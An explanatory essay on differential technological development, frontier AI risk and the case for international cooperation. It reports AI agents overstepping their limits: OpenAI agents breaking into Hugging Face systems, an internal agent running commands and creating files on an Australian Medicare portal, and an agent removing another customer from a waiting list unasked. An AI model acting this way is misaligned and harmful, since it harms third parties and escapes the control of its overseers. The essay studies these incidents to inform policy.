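# Differential Technological Development and the Foundations of International Cooperation on AI

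## Frontier AI and the problem of steering it across borders

Differential technological development is the proposal to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. Much recent discussion concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these models, and people in nearly every country use them. A state or company that holds back on its own may be overtaken by a rival, so the proposal soon raises the question of international cooperation.

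### How developers make a frontier model

A general-purpose model is a neural network, which is software that passes data through many layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. Training software sets the weights automatically. It feeds the network an example, measures how far the output misses the target, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After very many corrections, the network produces useful outputs, though its makers often cannot explain how a given input leads to a given output.

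Developers build frontier AI in stages, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey written with advice from experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. They first collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and other material, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the stage that takes the most compute, the network processes this material for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge but little tendency to follow instructions. Post-training then teaches the model to follow them. The model imitates worked examples, and reinforcement learning then makes outputs more likely if they score well with human raters or on an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. Finally, the company builds the model into a product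 with filters, web access and other tools. A product that plans and carries out tasks through such tools, with little supervision, is an AI agent.

Compute is the computing work that training and use require, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). For an ordinary network, a common rule of thumb puts the compute of pre-training at

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. The six stands for two operations per weight to process each token and about four more to work out the correction. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 10^24 operations. A single chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would take some 475 years over this, while 10,000 such chips would finish in about 17 days. Hence the data centres, and the money. Bengio and colleagues put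 the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and they report that training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

Training compute is a weaker indicator of a model's capabilities than it once was. Developers now get large gains by having a model generate many intermediate steps before its final answer, which shifts some of the compute from training to use. They can also use distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to Bengio and colleagues, some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it cannot advance the frontier, but it lets others catch up cheaply even when the stronger model's owner keeps its weights secret.

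### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

All this spending produces a file of numbers. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model without paying to train it again. Many companies keep the file on their own servers and let customers send requests to the model. This lets the companies watch for misuse, close accounts, or correct a fault for all users at once.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the model file, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. ("Open source" is a stricter term that ordinarily also covers the training code and data.) The benefits are considerable. Researchers without a large budget can study the model, a small firm can adapt it to a minority language, and a hospital can run it without sending patients' data to another company's servers. The drawbacks also come from publishing the file. Hosting sites such as Hugging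 Face and GitHub can take a model down, which deters casual users, but people who have already downloaded it can keep it or post it elsewhere. The developer cannot force those copies to be fixed. With some further training, users can also remove the refusals added in post-training.

Whether a release is dangerous depends on what was available before it. Some analysts therefore ask about marginal risk, which is how much a release raises the danger above what existing models and other technologies already pose. Bengio and colleagues note that a series of releases may each pass this test by adding an acceptable amount of risk, yet add a large amount in total. They estimated early in 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year. If that is roughly right, a company that keeps a dangerous capability on its own servers delays its spread by months, or longer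 if the developers of open-weight models also hold back.

Attackers can also steal model weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers, which in practice means states.

### Who builds frontier AI

As of late 2026, the main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The best-known Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, and Chinese companies have become especially important as publishers of open-weight models. Companies elsewhere, such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, also build general-purpose models, though generally not the most capable ones. According to a count that Bengio and colleagues reproduce, 64.5% of the "notable" models of 2024 came from the United States and 24.2% from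 China. The count is only a rough guide to who leads at the frontier, because it covers a single year and includes models that were notable for their citations or number of users.

Chip production is even more concentrated. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the processors used to train large models, although Google and some others design their own. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced processors. It depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Chinese firms also produce AI chips, but export controls have kept them from getting those machines. A few governments therefore have some control over who can train a frontier model, and they do not all agree on how to use it.

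### The risks, and how far experts disagree

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into three categories. Malicious use covers people who use AI to commit fraud, manipulate others, launch cyberattacks or develop biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include ordinary accidents, such as faulty code or bad medical advice, and loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control. Systemic risks include effects of widespread use, such as lost jobs and weakened human judgement.

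The same survey describes governments that increasingly treat AI as economically and strategically important, but it has no heading for conflict between states. Any discussion of international restraint should include such conflict, because a government that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage from AI has a reason to cut corners, or to act before that happens.

The size of these risks is disputed. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, which is weaker than having evidence that the models would. Opinion varies more widely on loss of control. Some experts find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published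 before December 2025, concluded that AI systems at that time lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control.

Later events have cast some doubt on that judgement. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face. A scientific panel of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly examined the breach. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio, who also chaired the February survey, said that three conditions had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict severe loss of control, but it declined to treat the uncertainty as reassurance. The two documents differ partly because they define loss of control differently. The panel uses the term when humans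 cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system, while the February survey reserves it for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. OpenAI did stop its agents, so the breach does not meet the survey's stricter definition.

### An American agent on an Australian portal

A smaller incident from the same summer shows how easily such a failure crosses a border. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament, OpenAI had set an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to obtain non-public data from one Australian agency, it turned to a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, early on 19 June, Australian time. It found a way to run instructions on the server through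 the public interface, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of the company's past training and evaluation runs. It told Australia on 10 September by emailing an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the message the next day, and the Prime Minister's office learned of it nine days after it arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, and the Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described it as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

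The harm was slight. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The portal was also an outdated system with an ordinary security hole, so the episode should not be read as a near-catastrophe. It matters because Australia had so little say. The agent was internal, so a rule that applied only to publicly released models would not have covered it. *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, in the Czech trade magazine Computertrends, also points out that the company alone decided whether to disclose the incident.

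Australia has since moved to change this. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that the government accepted more than 15 recommendations from an urgent review, including one that would require AI companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. OpenAI told a parliamentary committee that it would support mandatory disclosure. A national law like this can make a foreign company report an accident, but it has much less influence over how that company trains its next model, and even less over a developer that does no business in Australia.

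### Why one country's rules do not suffice

The difficulty goes deeper than one badly handled email for several general reasons, the most familiar of which is dual use. Any kitchen knife that can cut bread can also wound. Likewise, a model that finds flaws in software can help the software's owner repair them or a thief exploit them. Some technologies are more one-sided than a knife. A smoke alarm, for example, is of little use to an arsonist. The case for changing the order of development depends on people being able to identify the one-sided technologies in advance.

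AI failures can also harm third parties, which economists call an externality. A factory that empties its waste into a river saves money, while the fishermen downstream bear the loss. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-security and signals intelligence agency, describes a domestic case in which an AI agent carried out its user's request partly by removing another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved the removal, the other customer had no part in the transaction, and the agent could not undo it. When a failure harms outsiders, a developer has too little reason to spend money on preventing it. Courts and regulators can partly correct this within one country, but outsiders who live abroad have no vote where the developer works and perhaps no practical way to sue.

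Public goods present the same problem on the benefit side. A village flood bank protects every house behind it, including those whose owners gave nothing towards it, and protecting one house leaves no less protection for the others. Each owner is therefore tempted to let the others pay. A published method for making models harder to misuse is a public good in this sense, and so is a lower chance of a worldwide disaster. States and companies will tend to supply less of both than they would all like.

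A village can settle the matter with a compulsory levy, but no authority has the power to tax, inspect and punish all states. The UN Security Council can order measures against a country, but any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto them. Scholars of international relations call this absence of a common government anarchy, a term that does not imply disorder. States still cooperate, for example on air traffic and postal services, but they have to do so through arrangements that each of them finds worth keeping.

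Such arrangements differ in how firmly they bind. A treaty creates duties under international law for the states that consent to it. A serious breach entitles the other parties to suspend their own obligations, though no police force will make the offender comply. A voluntary commitment creates no such duty, and a party that drops it usually risks only its reputation. Most arrangements for managing the risks of frontier AI have so far been voluntary. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models, and they find little evidence on how well such measures work over time. Governments have also made political statements. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that 22 countries adopted a declaration on 21 September 2026 that AI must remain under human direction and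 control. Such a declaration ordinarily records an intention and leaves each signatory free to decide how to act on it.

Binding agreements limit what a country may decide for itself, can take years to negotiate, and can fix in place a rule that later evidence shows to be mistaken. The last drawback is especially serious in AI, where the best systems improve from month to month. Accepting it makes sense only if restraint can achieve something. The first question is therefore whether anyone can steer the order in which technologies arrive, so that protection comes before the danger it is meant to meet. If the answer is at least partly yes, the second question is whether rivals can steer it together when they have no authority above them and good reasons to distrust each other.

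## What differential technological development means

The term comes from *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), a paper on the ways humanity might destroy itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that anyone could fully ban a technology with large commercial value, but he thought people could influence how fast each technology arrives, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed that people try to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and bring helpful ones into use sooner, above all any that make other technologies less hazardous. One of his main examples was nanotechnology. He feared microscopic machines that could copy themselves and eat up the biosphere, and he wanted defences in use before many independent powers could build such machines.

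### Changes in Bostrom's wording

Bostrom reworded the principle in *Superintelligence* (2014) and used the new wording again in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). It calls for slowing the "development" of dangerous technologies, where the 2002 definition had "implementation". The difference matters for AI because a company could develop a dangerous model and never use it, which would satisfy a rule about implementation, but a thief could still copy the weights. The older word is better for protective technologies, since a vaccine protects people only if it is used. Bostrom may not have meant much by the change, since the 2002 paper mentions development and implementation together just before the definition. A sensible reading is that dangerous technologies should be slowed from the laboratory onwards, and protective ones sped up all the way into use.

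The later wording also emphasises existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The 2002 definition refers to dangerous technologies in general, although the paper it comes from is about existential risk. In 2019 Bostrom widened the principle to cover technologies that could devastate civilisation without ending it, for instance by killing at least 15% of the world's population. An even wider reading seems best for policy. An engineered epidemic that killed a million people would be reason enough to want better vaccines, and a government can act on that without first deciding whether biotechnology could end humanity.

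Bostrom's 2019 article also states the aim more exactly. Ideally, protection arrives before the danger, and if that is impossible, it should arrive as soon afterward as possible. The exposed period is the time between the arrival of a dangerous capability and the arrival of adequate protection against it. Suppose the capability would otherwise arrive in six years and the protection in ten, leaving an exposed period of four years. If funders bring the protection forward by two years and regulators delay the capability by one, the exposed period shrinks to one year without anyone having to stop a technology permanently.

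### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs, Jacob Swett, Allan Dafoe and Anders Sandberg addressed how one technology lowers the risk from another, which Bostrom's definition does not explain. They did so in a 2022 working paper and then in a peer-reviewed article, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), titled with their new name for the idea. *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter by Sandberg based partly on the joint work, states their rule as "leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing". This is narrower than Bostrom's definition. A better hearing aid is beneficial, but it makes no other technology less dangerous, so the rule gives no reason to develop it sooner.

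A preprint on differential technology development by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues describes three kinds of protective technology. Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself. Sandberg's examples include equipment that captures carbon from fossil-fuel power stations and, for AI, alignment, which is the attempt to design systems that are motivated to behave safely. Defensive technologies protect people from the dangerous technology without changing it. A vaccine can protect against an engineered virus, and a program that finds and repairs security holes can protect against AI-assisted hacking. Substitute technologies provide similar benefits with less risk. Solar power can replace coal, and a model that only predicts the shapes of proteins might replace a general-purpose agent in a drug company's laboratory.

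The line between safety and defence is blurry. Sandberg counts seat belts as defensive because they leave the basic car unchanged, but carmakers have to build them in, so they could equally count as safety technology. In practice, the category matters less than whose cooperation each protection needs. Alignment methods help only if the model's developer adopts them, whereas a hospital can repair its own software whatever a foreign developer does. A substitute technology helps only if users prefer it or a law makes them switch.

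Low-emission energy is the model case for Sandbrink and colleagues. Sandberg explains the economics with Swanson's law, an observed regularity by which the price of solar modules falls about 20% with every doubling of the total volume shipped. After n doublings the price is

P(n) = P(0) × 0.8^n

Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase in volume, would cut the price to about 11% of its original level. Governments that paid for expensive panels early on therefore helped make panels cheap sooner, and cheap panels attract buyers who have no interest in the climate. The law describes a pattern and does not prove that purchases alone caused the fall in price, since research and better factories also contributed. Coal was widespread long before solar power could compete with it, so a protective technology can still be worth speeding up after the harmful one has spread.

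However, energy is an unusually favourable case for substitution. Electricity from a solar panel runs a refrigerator as well as electricity from coal, at least when the sun is shining. A model that can do only one scientific task is a much poorer replacement for one that can do hundreds.

### How the idea differs from its relatives

Slowing all technology is different from differential technological development and can even work against it. In the earlier example, the dangerous technology was six years away and the protective technology was ten years away. If all research ran at half speed, they would arrive after twelve and twenty years, and the period without protection would double from four years to eight. A general slowdown could still help if governments used the extra years to get better at handling dangerous inventions. Bostrom rejects a complete halt because it would require inventors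 nearly everywhere to stop work and would leave humanity in permanent stagnation, which he considers an existential catastrophe.

The precautionary principle concerns how much evidence a government needs before it acts. Its definitions vary widely, according to *RECIPES*, an article by the Dutch Rathenau Instituut about an EU-funded study of precaution and innovation. A common version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, holds that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. A regulator can apply this to a single pesticide without considering any other technology. Differential technological development, by contrast, always involves comparing technologies, and it may recommend speeding up one whose effects are uncertain, such as a new type of vaccine, because a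 worse danger is coming.

In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon extended the idea beyond technology. They proposed "differential intellectual progress", which gives priority to intellectual progress that reduces risk over intellectual progress that increases it. Progress that reduces risk can include advances in philosophy. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013) adds a more cosmopolitan outlook and better social institutions. How much this differs from Bostrom's principle depends on what "technology" means. In 2019 he used the word broadly enough to include scientific ideas and the design of institutions, which leaves little difference. If the word has its ordinary meaning, differential intellectual progress covers treaties and better theories of ethics, which Bostrom's principle does not.

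Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, in his essay "My Techno-Optimism" (2023). The name is a reply to effective accelerationism, a movement that favours faster progress in all technology. Buterin wants to accelerate mainly technologies that favour defence. He also wants the protection they provide to be decentralised, so that it does not depend on a central authority that decides who deserves it. Cleaner indoor air and more secure software meet this second condition, since a building's owner or a software company can provide them without giving anyone power over the rest of society.

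Buterin's added requirement of decentralisation matters for surveillance. In 2002 Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies to pursue vigorously, because it makes regulations easier to enforce. A central system that watched everyone would fail Buterin's test however many attacks it prevented. But Buterin's own position later became harder to keep purely decentralised. In a 2025 follow-up, he considered that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, might arrive before the defences were ready. He favoured legal liability as a first response and discussed a stronger one, a worldwide ability to cut the available compute by 90 to 99% for a year or two. He suggested dividing the authority to use it among several international bodies.

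### Submarines, missile shields and vaccines

People often shorten differential technological development to "defence before offence". In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Michael Nielsen (2024) tests this phrase on specific technologies. He reports that well-informed people often think it obvious whether a technology is defensive or offensive, but disagree about which it is.

One of Nielsen's cases is second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, for instance with missiles on hidden submarines. These weapons look offensive because they can destroy cities, but they also remove a rival's hope of winning by surprise, which may prevent anyone from using nuclear weapons. Nielsen thinks the balance between these effects depends on factors such as the owner's military doctrine and how easily the same weapons could be used in a first strike.

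A missile shield presents the opposite difficulty. Ronald Reagan's 1980s plan to protect the United States against long-range missiles looked defensive, but many analysts thought it would make an American first strike more likely and might provoke the Soviet Union into acting rashly. Suppose a rival has 1,000 warheads and the shield can stop 100. In a full attack, 900 would get through. But if the shield's owner strikes first and destroys 950, the shield can stop the remaining 50. An imperfect shield is therefore most useful to a country that attacks first. The two superpowers had accepted this reasoning in 1972, when they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and strictly limited their own defences. Sorting technologies simply into offensive and defensive would imply that the treaty was a mistake. *Beyond Defensive Technology*, a forum post, raises a similar worry about bunkers, since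 a country with better ones may be readier to start a war.

Vaccines are an easier case, and Nielsen thinks they clearly reduce risk on the whole. But a government could develop a vaccine as part of a biological weapons programme, give it to its own soldiers and withhold it from the enemy. Sharing the vaccine with every country would make the technology safer, because the weapon would then lose most of its value.

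In all these cases, a technology's effect on risk can change even if its engineering stays the same. The shield is threatening because its owner also has missiles that can destroy the rival's weapons on the ground. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence*, in a passage quoted in the essay *Differential technological development*, that a technology's effect depends partly on when people develop it, "by whom, and in what context". Whether a technology is protective therefore depends on its setting. It is protective if its earlier arrival would lower the total expected harm, given who will hold it, what else exists and how rivals are likely to respond.

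Bostrom's 2002 paper treats advances that help offence and defence equally as neutral for security, with one awkward exception. If "countries we identify as responsible" make the advances, the lead they gain over potential enemies counts as an advantage. Most governments consider themselves responsible, so if the United States and China both applied this exception, each would have a reason to speed up the same technologies, and neither would be safer.

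### Whether the category is still useful

Nielsen's concern is partly practical, because funders increasingly support projects on the grounds that they count as differential technological development. If that classification is wrong, the money may add to the danger. A cautionary example is Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies especially worth promoting, which included superintelligence. Bostrom argued that the world would have to face its dangers anyway and that it could speed up defences against nanotechnology. Nielsen replies that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He suspects that few people would now call work on superintelligence protective, though he has come to think it plausible that superintelligence will be essential for developing protection.

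Giving up on foresight and dealing with problems only as they become imminent would be a poor policy where protection takes years to build. Large quantum computers, for example, would be able to break nearly all the encryption now in use, and Sandberg describes the effort to install encryption that can withstand them before they exist. Waiting would leave today's messages exposed, because an eavesdropper can store them now and read them later. This danger follows from what a quantum computer does, and the new encryption acts directly on it. Sandberg thinks the approach works less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and hard to predict. Asking whether AI is protective is therefore not useful, but somebody could investigate whether a particular AI tool would help hospitals repair their software faster than it helps thieves break in.

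In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) moves further from sorting technologies. He argues that a deep enough understanding of reality is "intrinsically dual use", because knowledge of how to control a system well can usually be used to make it worse. He compares trying to build a safe and powerful AI system to trying to make matches safe for fire. Societies deal with fire mostly by changing the world around the match, and the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety as of 2014. He therefore sees the main problem as how a civilisation can supply enough safety, especially where the harm is slow or falls on third parties and companies have little reason to prevent it. This explains well why protection is scarce, but the category of protective technology is still needed, because someone has to decide which alarms, materials and building rules to pay for.

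Nielsen's 2024 advice to reassess regularly and seek independent judgements from varied sources is a better guide to using the concept. Even one of his clear examples of a protective technology, flame-retardant building material, has needed reassessment. In 2013 the parties to the Stockholm Convention on persistent pollutants agreed to phase out HBCD, a flame retardant common in building insulation, because it was toxic and accumulated in living things. Reducing the risk of fire was still a good aim, and manufacturers could turn to other retardants.

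Sandbrink and his co-authors also made their claim more modest. The original abstract of *Differential technology development* (2022) proposed a "principle", while the preprint as revised in 2023 offers "one lens" for generating policy options that then need wider consideration. The later description seems right. The idea is useful for comparing particular projects if the person comparing them names the danger, who is likely to hold the technology, and how others are likely to respond. Some protections, such as openly published encryption standards, reduce danger in almost any setting, while others, such as missile shields, may do so only if rivals first agree on who will have them and how many.

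## The argument for changing the order in which technologies arrive

Even if some technologies are clearly protective, it does not follow that anyone can or should try to get them first. The argument for differential technological development needs four premises:

1. Unless research stops, people will develop every important technology sooner or later.
2. The order in which technologies arrive changes the total risk.
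3. People can foresee the effects of technologies well enough to choose a better order.
4. Someone has the power to change the timing.

If all four premises are true, trying to keep a dangerous technology away forever will fail, but developing the protection sooner is possible and worthwhile. If the technology is not inevitable, the order may still matter, but a permanent ban might be the better policy. If any of the other three premises is false, there is either nothing to gain from changing the order or no way to do it.

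### Whether important technologies are bound to arrive

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) called the claim of inevitability the technological completion conjecture. According to the conjecture, unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology could possibly give them.

The best support for this is that knowledge spills over from one field to another. Even if every funder refused to pay for work on some dangerous capability, scientists in other fields would still build better instruments and learn more about nature. In time, someone would reach the capability by an indirect route, or the neglected route would become so easy that a tiny effort would be enough. In 2002, for example, virologists at Stony Brook University built a working poliovirus from short pieces of DNA ordered from a commercial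 supplier. The supplier was in business because many laboratories wanted cheap DNA for harmless work.

Bostrom noted that the conjecture would be false if some capability were possible in principle but too difficult ever to reach, or if people never developed a technology that they could have. Cases of lasting restraint are evidence for the second possibility. Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, but three decades later no birth of a cloned human has been confirmed. Nielsen thinks that opponents of nuclear power stopped or long delayed some nuclear technologies without getting them banned, by making them too expensive to develop. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) give weather modification as another example. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and Cremer and Kemp believe that a 1976 convention against hostile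 uses of such techniques curtailed further research.

None of these cases is conclusive. In 2018, Chinese researchers announced the birth of two monkeys cloned by the method that had produced Dolly, so the technique came closer to working in humans even while the restraint on human cloning held. The weather convention forbids only hostile uses, and several countries still seed clouds to make rain. Nuclear reactors run in about 30 countries, so opponents limited the use of an existing technology, although they may also have kept engineers from exploring better designs. All three technologies also had fairly good alternatives or few eager buyers, whereas frontier AI has many eager buyers, including armed forces.

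Cremer and Kemp complain more broadly that scholars of existential risk lean on technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own path whatever people decide. This leads the scholars to ask which hazards are coming, but seldom who is creating them and why. As a counterexample, Cremer and Kemp cite early industrialists, who adopted coal-fired steam engines when water mills were more reliable and efficient, because engines could stand in cities full of people desperate for work. The example shows that social conditions decide which technology spreads first, which counts against treating the timing as fixed. It does not refute the conjecture, since both technologies existed.

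In an earlier version, Cremer and Kemp (2021) pointed out that the same scholars often consider stopping dangerous biological research. They had seen no convincing argument that banning such research is more feasible than banning AI, and they suggested that the scholars might simply want advanced AI. That suspicion is hard to test, but the inconsistency is a fair criticism. Anyone who says that halting AI is infeasible should explain what makes AI different. One plausible answer is its commercial value.

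In a passage of *Superintelligence* reproduced in the essay *Differential technological development*, Bostrom points out a double standard. When a government proposes to cut research funding because of a risk, scientists often reply that someone else will do the work anyway. They almost never say this when the government proposes to increase funding, although the same reasoning would make the extra money pointless. Bostrom also explains how a belief in inevitability can help to produce a harmful technology. Suppose a technology brings its inventors a small benefit but imposes a larger total harm on everybody. Someone who is sure that others will develop it may conclude that the harm will happen regardless, and that they might as well take the benefit. If every country reasons this way, the technology arrives even though all of them would have preferred to do without it.

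The conjecture's importance for policy is limited because it sets no date. It is compatible with fifty years of successful restraint, which might be long enough to prepare. The argument needs only a weaker claim, that a technology with large benefits will probably arrive within a period for which governments can plan, and that they cannot rely on a ban to hold forever. In 2002, Bostrom argued that some people will evade bans on such technologies. He allowed that an imperfect ban may be enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach could be fatal if the ban covers a machine that copies itself. Nielsen replies that the locks on his house would not stop a determined burglar, but he still has them. A lock is especially useful if it holds until help comes, and a temporary ban can similarly hold until protection is in place.

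### How the order changes the risk

A small model shows why timing matters. The numbers are purely illustrative and estimate nothing about any real technology. Suppose a dangerous capability arrives in year 3 and adequate protection in year 5. While the world is exposed, it faces a constant hazard rate h of 5% a year, and before and after that it faces none. If the exposed period lasts L years, the total risk of catastrophe is

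R = 1 − e^(−h × L)

With h = 0.05 and L = 2, R is about 9.5%. The table shows how this changes with the timing.

| What changes | Danger arrives | Protection arrives | Exposed period | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 3 | Year 5 | 2 years | 9.5% |
| Protection comes a year earlier | Year 3 | Year 4 | 1 year | 4.9% |
| Danger comes a year later, protection on its original date | Year 4 | Year 5 | 1 year | 4.9% |
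| All research slows, so that both dates stretch by half | Year 4.5 | Year 7.5 | 3 years | 13.9% |
| Danger comes a year later, and protection takes two years from then | Year 4 | Year 6 | 2 years | 9.5% |

Bringing the protection forward by a year roughly halves the risk. Slowing everything equally raises the risk, because the dangerous interval lasts longer. In the last row, researchers can start work on the protection only once the danger exists. For example, nobody can make a vaccine against an unknown virus before the virus appears. Delaying the danger then delays the protection by the same amount, so the total risk does not change.

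Real technologies do not arrive on a single date, and protection is usually partial. A more serious objection is that some risks do not build up over time. Suppose the danger is that a developer will switch on a system it cannot control, and that this carries a one-off risk of 10%. Protection then helps only if it is ready before the system is switched on, and arriving one year afterwards is no better than arriving two years afterwards. The order of arrival matters even more in this case, but shortening the exposed period without changing the order achieves nothing.

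### What this implies for pausing AI

The effect of an AI pause depends on which research it stops. If all AI research, including safety research, halts for a year, both dates move back by a year. People gain a worthwhile extra year of life before the danger begins, but the risk is still 9.5%.

A pause on training more capable models is more useful if protective work continues without them. Hospitals can repair their software, and DNA suppliers can get better at screening orders, without next year's AI. A pause can also help if people use the time to make the exposed period less dangerous. If they cut the hazard rate from 5% to 3% a year, two years of exposure carry a risk of 5.8%.

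Pausing before anyone has trained a dangerous model achieves least when researchers need that model to develop the protection against it. If they must study a deceptive model for two years to learn how to detect its deception, delaying its creation does not shorten those two years. It would be better to pause after one developer has built the model but before others can use or copy it, so that researchers can study it while very few people have access to it. The developer would have to recognise the danger in time and keep the weights secure.

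The best-known call for a pause, the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to agree on shared safety protocols. Under the model, most of the benefit would have come from agreeing on those protocols.

A pause by a single developer can increase the risk. Suppose the developer that pauses was also working on the protection, and the pause delays it until year 6, while a rival still produces the dangerous capability in year 3. The exposed period is then three years, and the risk is 13.9%. Whether a pause helps therefore depends on how many leading developers join it and what they do in the meantime.

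### Whether faster growth lowers the total risk

If slowing everything can raise the risk, speeding everything up might lower it. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) generalize this idea, arguing that people who care about humanity's long-term survival should usually want faster technological development.

In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. The probability that humanity never suffers an existential catastrophe of its own making is

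S = e^(−X)

where X, the cumulative risk, is the hazard rate added up over all future time. To find X, one can also take each level of technology in turn, multiply its hazard rate by the time spent there, and add up the results. Doubling the speed of progress halves the time spent at every level, so it halves X. If X were 0.2, for example, the chance of catastrophe would be about 18%, and doubling the speed would reduce it to 9.5%.

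In this model, if progress stops while the hazard rate is above zero, X grows without limit and a catastrophe becomes certain in the long run. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to its state in 1924. The yearly hazard may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and after enough repetitions one would presumably end badly.

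All this assumes that the world eventually becomes very safe. If it does not, X is infinite and a temporary burst of progress changes nothing. To explain why the world might become safer, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up consumption for safety. Consumption is C = A × x, where A is the level of technology and x is a number between 0 and 1 that the planner chooses. The hazard rate is

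δ = c × A^α × x^β

where c is a constant and β is greater than α. Take α = 1 and β = 2, and suppose technology doubles. If the planner leaves x alone, people consume twice as much and face twice the hazard. If the planner halves x, people consume exactly as much as before and the hazard rate falls by half. A planner in a rich society has good reason to choose something closer to the second option, because extra consumption adds little to lives that are already comfortable, and people with good lives have more to lose.

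The hazard rate can therefore rise and later fall as society gets richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the inverted U that some economists find when they plot pollution against income. Faster growth brings the decline sooner. It may even make the planner more careful today, since a better future is worth more protection. The result holds only if the value of extra consumption declines quickly enough. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), standard economic models predict that richer societies will give more weight to safety, and these models seem consistent with the data.

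However, the simple result applies only when everything that affects the hazard speeds up equally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if the risky technology speeds up while safety policies and tools improve at a fixed pace, an avoidable catastrophe can become certain. They also acknowledge that speeding up vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may do more for safety than changing the pace of all research. Their paper is thus compatible with differential technological development. They argue against a general slowdown, but their argument doesn't directly support speeding up AI alone.

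The planner is also an idealisation. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of an earlier draft, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that fear of being conquered can motivate spending on war and dangerous technology however rich a country is. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the fall in risk. This seems to be the most important weakness for AI. Two rich rivals may both want more safety but not pursue it, because neither will slow down alone. The planner also responds to new dangers immediately, whereas legislatures can take years.

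The argument for speed is even weaker if the risk comes from the act of developing a technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, following the economist Charles Jones, compare this to Russian roulette. If each new experiment carries a fixed chance of disaster, running the same experiments sooner leaves the total chance unchanged, and stopping early can lower it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a related point about progress in general, in a passage quoted in *Differential technological development*. He thought that replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900 would make little difference in the long run, because the same things would happen a century sooner. He is right about risks that come from particular events, but getting through a dangerous period faster does help with risks that people run every year, such as the risk of nuclear war.

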